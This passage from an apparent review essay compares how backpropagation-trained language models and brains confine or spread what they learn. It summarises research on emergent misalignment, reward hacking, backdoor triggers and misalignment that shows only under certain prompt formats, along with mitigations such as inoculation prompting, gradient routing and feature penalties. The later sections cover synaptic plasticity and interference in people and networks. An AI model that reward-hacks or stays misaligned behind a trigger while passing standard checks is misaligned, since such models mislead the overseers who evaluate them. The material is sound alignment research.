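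The most important result for the case against backpropagation concerns emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets (insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic tastes), adding the same instruction to each, which described the assistant as malicious and evil. Misalignment on other subjects fell sharply in all three cases, to nearly zero, although the experimenters had changed only the prompts. The models had still learned the narrow behaviour, which they showed even without the instruction.

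The method has some drawbacks. The instruction about Spanish weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, though this did not happen in a Qwen model. Wichers and colleagues taught a small model to solve problems about common divisors from examples in which the assistant always agreed with the user. Most of the successful instructions slightly reduced its accuracy on those problems. The wording of the instruction can also matter a great deal. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

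Inoculation can still work when only some of the training data is bad. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming solutions, half of which cheated and half of which were correct. Whichever instruction they used, the model was better at programming after training than before. Adding the instructions to entirely clean data did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, but in one case the model became worse at following instructions in general. Tan and colleagues also had some success without knowing which examples were bad, using an instruction that described misbehaviour occurring only when the prompt contained something unusual. An instruction without that condition was much less effective, so an experimenter who can't label each example still needs a fairly accurate description of the problem.

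### Sending updates to chosen weights

Gradient routing uses labels on the training data to decide which parts of a network can learn from each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's calculation of its answer unchanged. They intervene when backpropagation sends the error signal back, multiplying the signal at each chosen unit by a mask:

signal passed back through unit i = m_i × ∂L/∂h_i

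Here L is the error, h_i is the unit's activity, and the mask m_i is usually 1 or 0, depending on the example. Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. When m_i is 0, no gradient passes back through h_i, so the example cannot change the unit's incoming weights by that route.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from it. They sent updates for the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and updates for 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for all pictures of 0 to 4. Without this separation of updates, a code learned from one group of digits also worked well for the other.

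Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve a few units and attention heads for a target topic and mask the weight updates themselves:

| Training text | During the forward calculation | During the update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as another topic | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
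| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights can change |

At the end of training, setting the reserved weights to zero should remove the topic. The method would fail if unlabelled text had taught the topic to the other weights, so Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage:

leakage = (target text that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (unlabelled target text in training)

In one run, a model saw 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, was 0.0067. In the largest model tested, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Deleting the labelled Spanish text would give a leakage of 1, because an ordinary model would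 learn from all the unlabelled Spanish text that remained.

Leakage is low because labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights. Unlabelled examples then use those features, so their updates tend to fall on the same weights. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than unlabelled English did. But Spanish and English are easy to tell apart, and a careless disposition may be harder to separate from competent advice.

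In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights, using a separate module for each of several specialised topics. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same prediction error. With half the labels missing, the score on topics the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with data filtering. Missing labels therefore weaken routing, but less than they weaken filtering.

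Routing can also harm a model's general performance. When Cloud and colleagues removed the region reserved for virology, the error initially rose by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology text. A short period of further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after retraining on two virology passages, the error remained 0.182 higher on virology and only 0.032 higher on general text. A later version of the method did less general damage. When Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, general performance fell by as much as if the model had been trained about 5% less.

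These experiments show that gradient training can store chosen knowledge in chosen weights, but none of them measured emergent misalignment. As with the rank-1 adapters, storing a lesson in a few weights doesn't confine its effects while those weights are active, so something has to switch the reserved weights off in other contexts. Roland and colleagues warn that even this may not work cleanly when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

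### Restraining selected features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead acts on the model's activity, without a context signal. The method is meant to block the broad solution so that the model has to learn a narrower one.

They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on bad financial advice and selected 20 features that controlled its misalignment, by much the same method as Wang and colleagues. They then started again from the original model with a new training objective:

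total loss = usual error + λ × average of Σ_k max(0, d_k × (z_k − z_k⁰))²

Here z_k is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. The direction d_k is +1 if misalignment strengthens the feature and −1 if misalignment weakens it. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

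Without the penalty, 40% of answers to the general test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little loss of coherence. A penalty a hundred times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. The same 20 features worked when the training data came from other domains. Averaged over six domains, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.72 percentage points, and reduced how often the models gave the bad advice they were trained on by 4.14% in relative terms. The method also balanced alignment and task learning better than inoculation prompting in this comparison.

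Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models could still learn the bad advice, possibly because the penalty leaves most of the models' activity alone and acts on each feature in only one direction. When Nadaf instead removed shared directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the model stopped learning the narrow behaviour as well.

The method needs no labels because the penalty applies to every example, but finding the features requires producing a misaligned model first. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

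The misalignment might have returned because later layers learned to work around the penalty, which acted on layer 20 of 32, but it still returned when those layers were frozen. Replacing the activity at layer 20 with the original model's activity, as the model generated each token, eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present there, probably in features outside the 20 that were penalised. A new search found other features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. These results fit Soligo and Turner's finding that the broad solution has a lower training error. If that is also true here, training will continue to push the model towards any broad solution that the penalty does not block.

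### Misalignment that returns with the training context

The models with backdoor triggers could pass the standard questions while misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in models without a planted trigger by asking the questions in forms that shared some feature with the harmful examples.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, both as usual and with an instruction to put each answer inside a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

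| Model | Usual format, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations had therefore taught the models when to be misaligned, without removing much of the misalignment. The questions in the Python format were still about wishes, boredom and ruling the world, so the misalignment depended on the format of the answer rather than the subject, and an effect confined to one context can still extend to every subject within it.

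Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the Python format only 0.41% of the time, though that was still about ten times the rate in the usual format.

In a control described earlier, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary questions, but when they gave the questions a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

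Inoculated models have the same weakness. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, a harmless instruction to be direct and honest could trigger misalignment. That instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The behaviour seems to have become tied to something broader than the meaning of the training instruction, perhaps to the presence of an instruction describing the model's character.

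Training a model on its own answers can tie misalignment more closely to the training context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. With the same instruction present, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After it trained on its own answers, similar or opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment. But this kind of training did not substantially protect a Qwen model in a related test. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

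### Why a gate needs contrasting examples

Clean data can strengthen a conditional habit as well as hide it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on reward-hacking answers given under the same instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, up slightly from 4.3% before training. When the training data also included clean answers to similar tasks without the instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed near its original level.

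They explain this with ridge regression, which fits data while keeping the fitted weights small. If every flawed example contains both the task and the instruction, the data don't determine which of them accounts for the behaviour. The task is usually the stronger signal, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the examples, and the instruction gets little weight. When the data also include clean examples of the same task, the task alone no longer predicts the behaviour, so the fit has to rely on the instruction.

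Suppose a network has two inputs, one for the task with a strength of 3 and one for the context with a strength of 1, and training requires an output of 1 when both are present. Starting from zero, gradient updates move the task and context weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

| Training examples | Weight on task | Weight on context | Output for a new task in the same context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed examples only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
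| Flawed examples and clean ones without the context | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new task doesn't use the old task's input or weight, so its output comes only from the context. Outside the context, that output is zero in both rows. The contrasting examples therefore make what the model learns depend on the context, but they also let it spread to new tasks within that context.

This network learns by the delta rule, which is local. Clarke and colleagues point to a similar effect in the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, where cues that appear together compete to predict an outcome. So learning rules other than backpropagation can also need contrast. A learner that met a bad habit in one setting, and never did the same task elsewhere, would have little basis for tying the habit to that setting.

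The regression is a simplified account that does not explain why a large enough set of flawed examples sometimes produced a conditional habit without any clean examples. It also leaves out the optimizer, which had a strong effect. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, one harmless habit they were trying to teach never appeared, and another appeared without being tied to its context. The form of the update can therefore affect whether a habit becomes conditional, even when backpropagation supplies every gradient.

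### Confinement and removal

What a model learns remains in the model even when it is confined to one context. Roland and colleagues showed this by gradually turning a specialised module back on, which returned its ability to the level of an ordinary model and left performance on general text unchanged. This suits their purpose, because a developer can give the ability to some users and withhold it from others. With inoculation or mixed data, a feature of the prompt acts as the switch, and a user can trigger it without knowing that it exists.

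Testing for removal instead requires measuring how much training the model needs to recover the lesson. Shilov and colleagues deleted the weights reserved for biology and then retrained the model on biology text. It needed 92 million tokens to match the performance of a model that had learned biology normally. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million, so it had probably kept much of its biology knowledge. A model whose original training data had been strictly filtered to exclude biology and related subjects also needed 92 million.

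## How local, sparse and context-dependent learning in the brain is

Developers have to add instructions, masks or penalties to gradient training to keep a lesson in one context. The case against backpropagation depends on the assumption that brains confine lessons by default, because synapses use local signals, few synapses change at a time, and the current situation determines which ones can change. Animal experiments give some support to each of these assumptions, but most of the experiments involve mice learning simple skills, and hardly any test what the animal then does in unrelated situations.

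### What happens at a synapse

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, small protrusions from the dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its input). Hebbian strengthening at a spine works roughly like this:

1. The sending neuron releases glutamate, a chemical messenger, while the receiving neuron is also active.
2. This combination opens channels called NMDA receptors, which let calcium into the spine.
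3. A large rise in calcium makes the spine grow and add receptors, so the next signal has a stronger effect. A small rise weakens the synapse.

Synaptic change can be confined to a single dendritic spine. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes an experiment that used a laser to release glutamate at single spines. The stimulated spine grew and responded more strongly, while its neighbours did not.

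In spike-timing plasticity, the change in a synapse also depends on the order of firing. The synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, points out that the original experiments used isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs. With the denser firing of a working brain, the simple timing rule no longer holds, and the result again depends on the overall level of activity.

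A three-factor rule involves a signal from outside the two neurons:

1. Activity at a synapse leaves a short-lived chemical mark, called an eligibility trace.
2. A neuromodulator such as dopamine arrives.
3. Synapses that still carry the mark change, and the others stay as they were.

Timing therefore limits learning from feedback. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) studied this in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* by simulating networks whose activity and weights change continuously. If an input lasts for a time T and an equally long error signal arrives with a delay Δ, the useful change in a weight is proportional to T − |Δ|, or zero if the delay is longer than the input. With an input of 200 milliseconds, a delay of 50 milliseconds would leave three quarters of the useful change. The networks recognised digits no better than chance once the delay reached the length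 of the input. An eligibility trace extends the time in which feedback can work, but not to the days that may pass before a programmer hears about a security hole. Feedback that late can work only if something reactivates the relevant neurons.

Behavioural-timescale plasticity has a window of several seconds. O'Reilly describes it in CA1, the output region of the hippocampus:

1. Neurons in a neighbouring region, CA3, send signals to a CA1 neuron as the animal moves about.
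2. Input from the entorhinal cortex, another region, triggers a plateau potential, a sustained rise in voltage in the CA1 neuron's far dendrites.
3. Synapses from CA3 that were active within a few seconds of the plateau change quickly, without needing many repetitions.

In all of these rules, a synapse uses only signals that reach it, so the claim of locality is right about the information available to the synapse. But some of those signals come from far away. Signals from the entorhinal cortex determine when a CA1 neuron learns, and dopamine reflects the outcome of a whole action. A correction can therefore spread without passing from neighbour to neighbour, contrary to the argument for containment.

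### How few synapses one lesson changes

Researchers can observe the same dendrites before and after training. *Sleep*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of a 2014 paper, describes an experiment in which mice learned to run on an accelerating rotating rod. A day later, only about 30% of the dendritic branches examined in the motor cortex had formed new spines faster than branches in untrained mice. The researchers also compared pairs of sibling branches on the same neuron and called the one with more new spines the high-formation branch.

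| Mice | New spines in a day, high-formation branch | New spines in a day, low-formation branch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Choosing whichever of two branches gained more new spines guarantees a gap between them, so the untrained mice are an essential comparison. Training widened the gap almost entirely by adding spines to one branch. The bottom row also shows that the brain grows many new connections even without training.

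New spines might form during learning without storing what was learned. To test this, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues built a probe that labels spines that have recently formed or grown, and shrinks them under blue light. Hoshiba and colleagues report that after mice learned the rotating rod task, 16.4% of neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex had remodelled spines, and 14.7% of the spines on those neurons were remodelled. In the deeper layer V, the figures were 22.6% and 5.0%. If the remaining neurons hardly changed, learning the task altered about 2.4% of all spines in the upper layers and 1.1% in layer V. According to UNC School of Medicine, each neuron involved had about 100 labelled spines.

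When the researchers shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost much of their new skill, and those that had improved most lost the most. The light did not have this effect on mice without the probe. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, a review, adds that the light reduced the skill immediately or one day after training, but not after two days, when the labels probably marked spontaneous growth.

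The most relevant control used a second skill, walking along a beam. Shrinking the spines that had grown during beam training left performance on the rod intact. The two skills used many of the same neurons, but their spines overlapped less. More than half of the spines strengthened by beam training had not been strengthened by rod training. So two skills can share neurons and still be stored largely in different synapses.

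This is good evidence that one motor skill can be separate from another, but limited evidence about how far the effects of learning spread. Erasing a lesson shows which synapses the skill needs, but reveals little about what else the lesson changed. The probe also misses spines that shrank or grew only slightly, just as a tolerance hides small changes when researchers count how many of a model's weights changed. It also covered only one brain region, and learning the skill may have changed others.

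Researchers can also mark whole cells. An engram is the group of neurons whose changes store a memory, and allocation is the process that selects them. In fear-memory experiments, reactivating hippocampal neurons that had been active during training was enough to bring back the learned response. Mice given a drug that blocked synaptic strengthening could not recall the training from natural cues, but shining light on the marked cells still brought back the response. Strengthening therefore seems to help natural cues activate the engram cells.

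Losing access to a memory can also be temporary. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, using light to activate the protein Rac1 in hippocampal engram cells caused immediate forgetting on day 4, but the memory had partly or fully recovered by day 7.

Which neurons store a memory depends partly on which are most excitable at the time of learning. This would keep the group small without tying it to a subject, so two unrelated lessons learned close together in time could share neurons.

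Learning that changes 1% or 2% of spines is far sparser than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But these experiments did not measure whether the affected neurons also take part in unrelated behaviour, which matters more for how far training effects spread than the number of spines changed.

### What switches plasticity on and off

A brain could keep lessons separate by letting synapses change only under certain conditions, and dendritic branches offer one way to do this. *The dendritic engram* explains that a dendritic spike (a surge of voltage within a dendrite) raises calcium in that branch and can trigger clustered synaptic changes there.

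The running experiment tested whether learning different tasks adds spines to different branches. Mice first ran forwards on the rod and, 12 hours later, ran either forwards again or backwards. A second forward session tended to add spines to the same branches as the first, but not to a statistically significant degree. Backward running added spines mainly to other branches. It reduced the survival of the earlier spines on those branches, but most of the spines from forward running survived because 78% of them were on the high-formation branches.

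This looks like context gating between two very similar tasks. But as with the reserved weights in gradient routing, it confines behaviour only if those branches stay inactive in other situations, and the researchers did not record branch activity during other tasks.

Inhibitory neurons can also block dendritic spikes and so prevent learning. According to *Somatostatin and Somatostatin-Containing Interneurons*, Sheffield and colleagues found in 2017 that inhibition of the dendrites dropped briefly in new environments, and that new place cells (hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot) formed during these drops. Something similar may happen in the cortex. *Somatostatin-Expressing Inhibitory Interneurons in Cortical Circuits* reports that the outermost layer of the motor cortex loses inhibitory contacts soon after training begins, as spines there reorganise. Mosso,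 Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-lasting, subtype-specific regulation of somatostatin interneurons during sensory learning*, found that one subtype of inhibitory neuron became less responsive as mice learned to link a touch stimulus with a reward. These are correlations, so the drop in inhibition might accompany learning without permitting it.

The clearest evidence on neuromodulators comes from a 2014 experiment by Yagishita and colleagues, which Bacvanski and colleagues cite. Dopamine strengthened a synapse only if it arrived shortly after activity there. Dopamine that arrived before the activity had no effect, because the activity had not yet left a trace for it to act on.

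These switches differ in how well they could keep a bad habit from spreading. Separate dendritic branches could keep two similar skills apart. Novelty and reward are less selective because they permit learning in whichever synapses are active. If a programmer gets praise for finishing early, dopamine could strengthen the synapses behind a particular shortcut and also those behind a general willingness to cut corners, provided both were active just before the praise.

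### Error signals that reach distant neurons

In an account from MIT, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says that learning from broadcast signals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because all the neurons get the same signal. A teaching signal tailored to each neuron would work better and would make the brain's learning more like backpropagation.

The cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, has more specific error signals. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes fibres that signal the size of an error to the neurons they contact, producing calcium responses that vary across those neurons' dendrites. In the cortex, such signals are harder to find because nobody knows what a given neuron should do to improve an animal's behaviour.

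*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang et al., 2025) solved this problem by assigning the neurons their roles. In each of six mice, the researchers let two groups of four or five neurons control the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. The researchers then compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity in its far dendrites, where feedback from other brain regions arrives.

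The dendrites of the two groups responded in opposite ways, whereas they should have responded alike if the brain broadcast one error signal. In all six mice, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the helpful neurons while the error was shrinking and in the unhelpful neurons while it was growing. Switching on inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer of the cortex eliminated this difference and disrupted learning.

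However, the signals were weak. A decoder using only the dendritic differences correctly predicted success or failure 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The added inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which could have disrupted learning by itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they just help with the task at that moment.

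The same opposing signals also appeared in neurons that did not control the pattern but whose activity resembled that of one of the two groups. If these are teaching signals, they also reach neurons that did not contribute to the error, so learning could alter any behaviour that depends on those neurons.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, show how cortex might produce such signals. Each area in their model contains representation neurons, which encode the input or a prediction of it, and error neurons. Learning involves four steps, which run continuously and at the same time:

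1. Error neurons receive errors from error neurons in other areas.
2. They multiply these errors by how responsive the nearby representation neurons are.
3. They send the result to those representation neurons, which shifts their voltage.
4. Each synapse onto a representation neuron changes in proportion to its incoming activity times the gap between the cell's actual voltage and the voltage its ordinary inputs would produce.

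Every signal used in the last step is available at the synapse, yet the update approximates backpropagation. On tests that required several areas to learn, the model performed as well as an ordinary network of the same size. Two rival models that compute errors within dendrites did poorly when errors had to cross more than two areas.

The model still needs error connections that match the forward ones. Max and colleagues propose that synapses could learn this match from random neural noise, but to save computation they gave their simulated networks noisy copies of the forward weights. Small variations between error neurons also easily disrupted learning, which would be a problem in a real brain. Where the model's updates stay close to backpropagation's, their effects should spread about as far.

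O'Reilly also argues that the cortex learns from errors, but without separate error neurons, because the cortex seems too densely interconnected to keep their signals apart. In this account, the same neurons first encode a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. The change in each neuron's activity between the two moments approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute.

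A recent experiment by Jang and colleagues supports part of this. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time, sometimes changing the rate halfway through.

| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change |

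A simple Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening in the last row, which had the most activity. So a synapse can respond to whether activity is rising or falling. But the experimenters imposed those changes, so the result cannot show that activity in a living brain rises and falls with errors made elsewhere. O'Reilly's conclusion that this is the only adequate theory of cortical learning goes well beyond the result.

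A test on human brains gives a less favourable result. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs. Eight people had brain scans that show where activity occurs, and four had magnetic recordings that show when it occurs. The researchers gave the same images to artificial vision networks and tried to predict the brain responses from the networks' activity and from the gradients that backpropagation computed.

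Gradients from all eight networks tested predicted some brain activity that the networks' forward activity did not. This extra match was strongest in higher visual areas and appeared roughly 0.5 to 1.7 seconds after the image. But its timing did not fit backpropagation. If the brain passed errors backwards through its visual areas, matches to the gradients should appear after matches to the forward activity, starting with the last layer and ending with the first. In the main network studied, gradients from every layer instead matched best at the same moment, which was also when the last layer's forward activity matched best. The arrangement of matches across brain areas did not fit backpropagation either.

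This is evidence against the brain running a recognisable backward pass. It is weaker evidence against gradient-like learning in general, because the networks' training objective may not resemble anything the viewers' brains were learning, and neither kind of recording can resolve individual synapses or separate cortical layers. The timing data had one sample every 33 milliseconds, which might be too coarse to show a fast backward sweep, although they did show the forward order.

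### How replay can carry one event further

Even if every synapse learned locally, a brain could still spread the effects of a single event by replaying it. In the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus stores an event quickly in a sparse code, which keeps it separate from similar events. The cortex learns slowly, using overlapping codes that capture what many events have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates stored events, and each replay changes the cortex a little. Goto and colleagues also start from the view that memories form in the hippocampus and later consolidate in the cortex (Neuroscience News, *A New Neural-Optic System Can Manipulate Memories*).

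Suppose each replay corrects 1% of the remaining error in the cortex. One exposure would then teach it 1% of the lesson, but 100 replays would teach it 63%. If the spread to another situation is 0.5, behaviour there would change by about 0.5% after the single exposure and 32% after the replays. Replay doesn't change the spread, which is a ratio, but it turns an effect too small to notice into a large one.

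The result also depends on what else the brain replays. Consider three situations in which learning about any one has a spread of 0.5 to each of the others. A new event calls for an output of 1, while the right output in the other two is 0. If the cortex learns by the delta rule until it stops changing, the outputs are:

| What the cortex replays | New event | Old situation | Third situation, never replayed |
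|---|---|---|---|
| New event only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New event and old situation | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Mixing in old memories protects them completely and partly protects the third situation. For the same reason, a week of ordinary decent behaviour could limit how a programmer's bad habit affects their behaviour elsewhere, as long as the brain replays some of that decent behaviour. A person who broods on one event is closer to the case in the first row.

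In the motor cortex, reactivation during sleep seems to concentrate the effects of learning more than spread them. Neurons that were active while mice ran became active again during non-REM sleep. Keeping the mice awake for seven hours after training reduced new spines on the high-formation branches from 9.3% to 4.9%, but did not significantly change the number on other branches. An extra training session did not fully make up for the lost sleep. When mice ran backwards between two periods of sleep, the neurons specific to forward running reactivated less in the second period, and fewer new spines formed on the branches that forward running had favoured. Recent experiences apparently compete for replay, which limits how far the effects of any one of them can spread. But the experiment did not show that the hippocampus drove this reactivation, and it tested a motor skill, which may not consolidate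 in the same way as memories of events.

Sleep can also be selective by weakening spines that learning did not use. *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* found that the benefit of sleep for a complex running task depended on how much those spines weakened. This is compatible with new spines forming on a few branches, since a brain could strengthen a small set of synapses while weakening the rest.

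In 2023, Sun and colleagues proposed that the cortex should take over only the parts of a memory that help it predict new experiences, while unpredictable details stay in the hippocampus. Transferring everything would make the cortex learn accidents as if they were rules. On this theory, a single odd event would have little effect on general behaviour, however vivid the memory. A shortcut that a programmer takes every day across many projects is much more predictable, so the cortex would learn it.

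## Comparing people and networks on the same sequence of tasks

Psychologists can test how far a lesson spreads by teaching people one task, then a second, and then returning to the first, and by giving the same sequence to a network that learns by backpropagation. The tasks are short laboratory exercises about places and categories, so they don't measure anyone's values, but they show whether people keep two lessons separate where networks mix them up.

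### Plants, seasons and a changing rule

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught 305 online participants where fictional plants grow on a planet. Each plant had a summer and a winter position on a ring, and within a task the angle from summer to winter was the same for every plant, for example 120° clockwise. Participants placed a plant for summer, saw the right answer, and then placed it for winter. They never saw the winter answer for one plant, so they had to work it out from the angle the other plants shared.

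The experiment had three phases:

1. In task A, people learned six plants, with ten rounds of practice.
2. In task B, they learned six new plants, again over ten rounds. Nobody told them that a new task had begun. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the "near" group and shifted by 180° for the "far" group.
3. People then returned to the task A plants, with feedback only on the summer positions.

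Accuracy was 1 minus the error as a fraction of 180 degrees, so a random guess scores 0.5 on average. Holton and colleagues measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy between the last round of task A and the first round of task B. To measure interference, they fitted two bell-shaped curves to each person's winter answers in the last phase, one centred on each rule. The interference score is the weight on the new rule's curve, from 0 to 1. They left out the 14% of people in the near and far groups who never learned the new rule.

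This score is close to a direct measure of spread. Someone in the near group who has learned task B has changed the rule by 30° for the new plants. If they use the new rule on a share p of trials with the old plants, their average answer for the old plants moves by p × 30°. Dividing this by the 30° change for the new plants gives a spread of p.

People who faced a similar rule (the near group) learned it more easily but forgot more than people who faced a dissimilar one (the far group). When the new plants appeared, the far group lost more accuracy than the other two groups. The near group then applied the new rule to the old plants more often than the far group did (the 95% confidence interval for the difference in interference scores was 0.08 to 0.31). Both results held in the first sample and a replication.

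Each person had a matching network, which received the same plants in the same order and learned by gradient updates. The networks showed the same pattern as the people, but more strongly. After task B, near networks applied the new rule to all the old plants, while far networks went back to the old rule without difficulty. The networks had more practice than the people, because each network went through its person's sequence 100 times.

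A simplified calculation suggests why the networks reused one rule but not the other. Suppose that after task A, the activity in the hidden layer encodes a plant's summer position, and the output weights turn it by the old rule to get the winter position. For a new plant, the summer error pushes the hidden activity towards the plant's correct summer position. The winter error pushes it in a direction that differs by δ, the angle between the two rules. With pushes of equal size 1, their sum has a size of

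2 × cos(δ/2)

The combined push is 2 when both tasks use the same rule, 1.93 when the rule shifts by 30° and 0 when it shifts by 180°. In the near condition (30°), the old arrangement is therefore almost as useful as before. The network places the new plants in it and then adjusts the output weights by 30°, which moves the old plants too. In the far condition (180°), the pushes cancel, so the network has to build a separate representation. Holton and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The planes of hidden activity for the two tasks coincided in the near networks and were at right angles in the far ones.

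### The same learning rule with different starting weights

The near group fell into two subgroups. Of the 80 people who had learned the new rule, 38 mostly applied it to the old plants, and 42 mostly returned to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first subgroup lumpers and the second splitters.

They could reproduce both types with the same learning rule by changing only the size of the initial random weights from the input to the hidden layer. Small initial weights produce "rich" learning. Hidden activity is almost zero at first, so training has to build a representation, and the one it builds is compact and shared by all the plants. Large initial weights produce "lazy" learning. Each plant already has its own random pattern across the 50 hidden units, and training mostly learns which output goes with each pattern. The similarity between two such patterns is typically only about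 0.14, positive or negative, so learning about one plant has little effect on the others.

| Near condition | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference score | high | low | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Change in winter accuracy on meeting new plants | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
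| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The measure in the first row was used to sort people into lumpers and splitters, so only the other rows are independent evidence. Lumpers were better at using the rule, while splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Splitters were also better at recalling whether they had first seen a plant in the first or second half of the study (90% correct vs. 76% for lumpers). Because each group did better at something, it is unlikely that one was simply paying more attention.

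The interference scores of the two kinds of network matter most for the case against backpropagation. Both kinds learned both tasks by gradient updates, yet the spread was five times as large in one as in the other. About half of the people in the near group also applied the new lesson beyond the new plants, although their synapses presumably follow whatever local rules brains use.

The match doesn't show that people learn by backpropagation, because Holton and colleagues didn't test a network with a local learning rule, which might have fitted the human data just as well. The size of the starting weights also has no known equivalent in the brain. They tried networks with replay, with separate modules, and with protection for weights that had mattered in task A, but none resembled the splitters, who avoided interference but learned the rule less well. A session of about 35 minutes may be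 too short for replay and consolidation in the brain to make much difference.

### When separate modules help

If a network stores each task in its own units, learning one task should do less harm to the other. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and a follow-up, *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), tested this on the plant task. Both papers compared a single recurrent network of 50 units with a modular network, in which one set of 25 units received task A plants and another set of 25 received task B plants. Both sets fed the same output weights, and both networks learned by gradient descent.

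The two designs performed about equally well with large starting weights. Interference rose sharply in the single network when the starting weights were small, but stayed low in the modular network.

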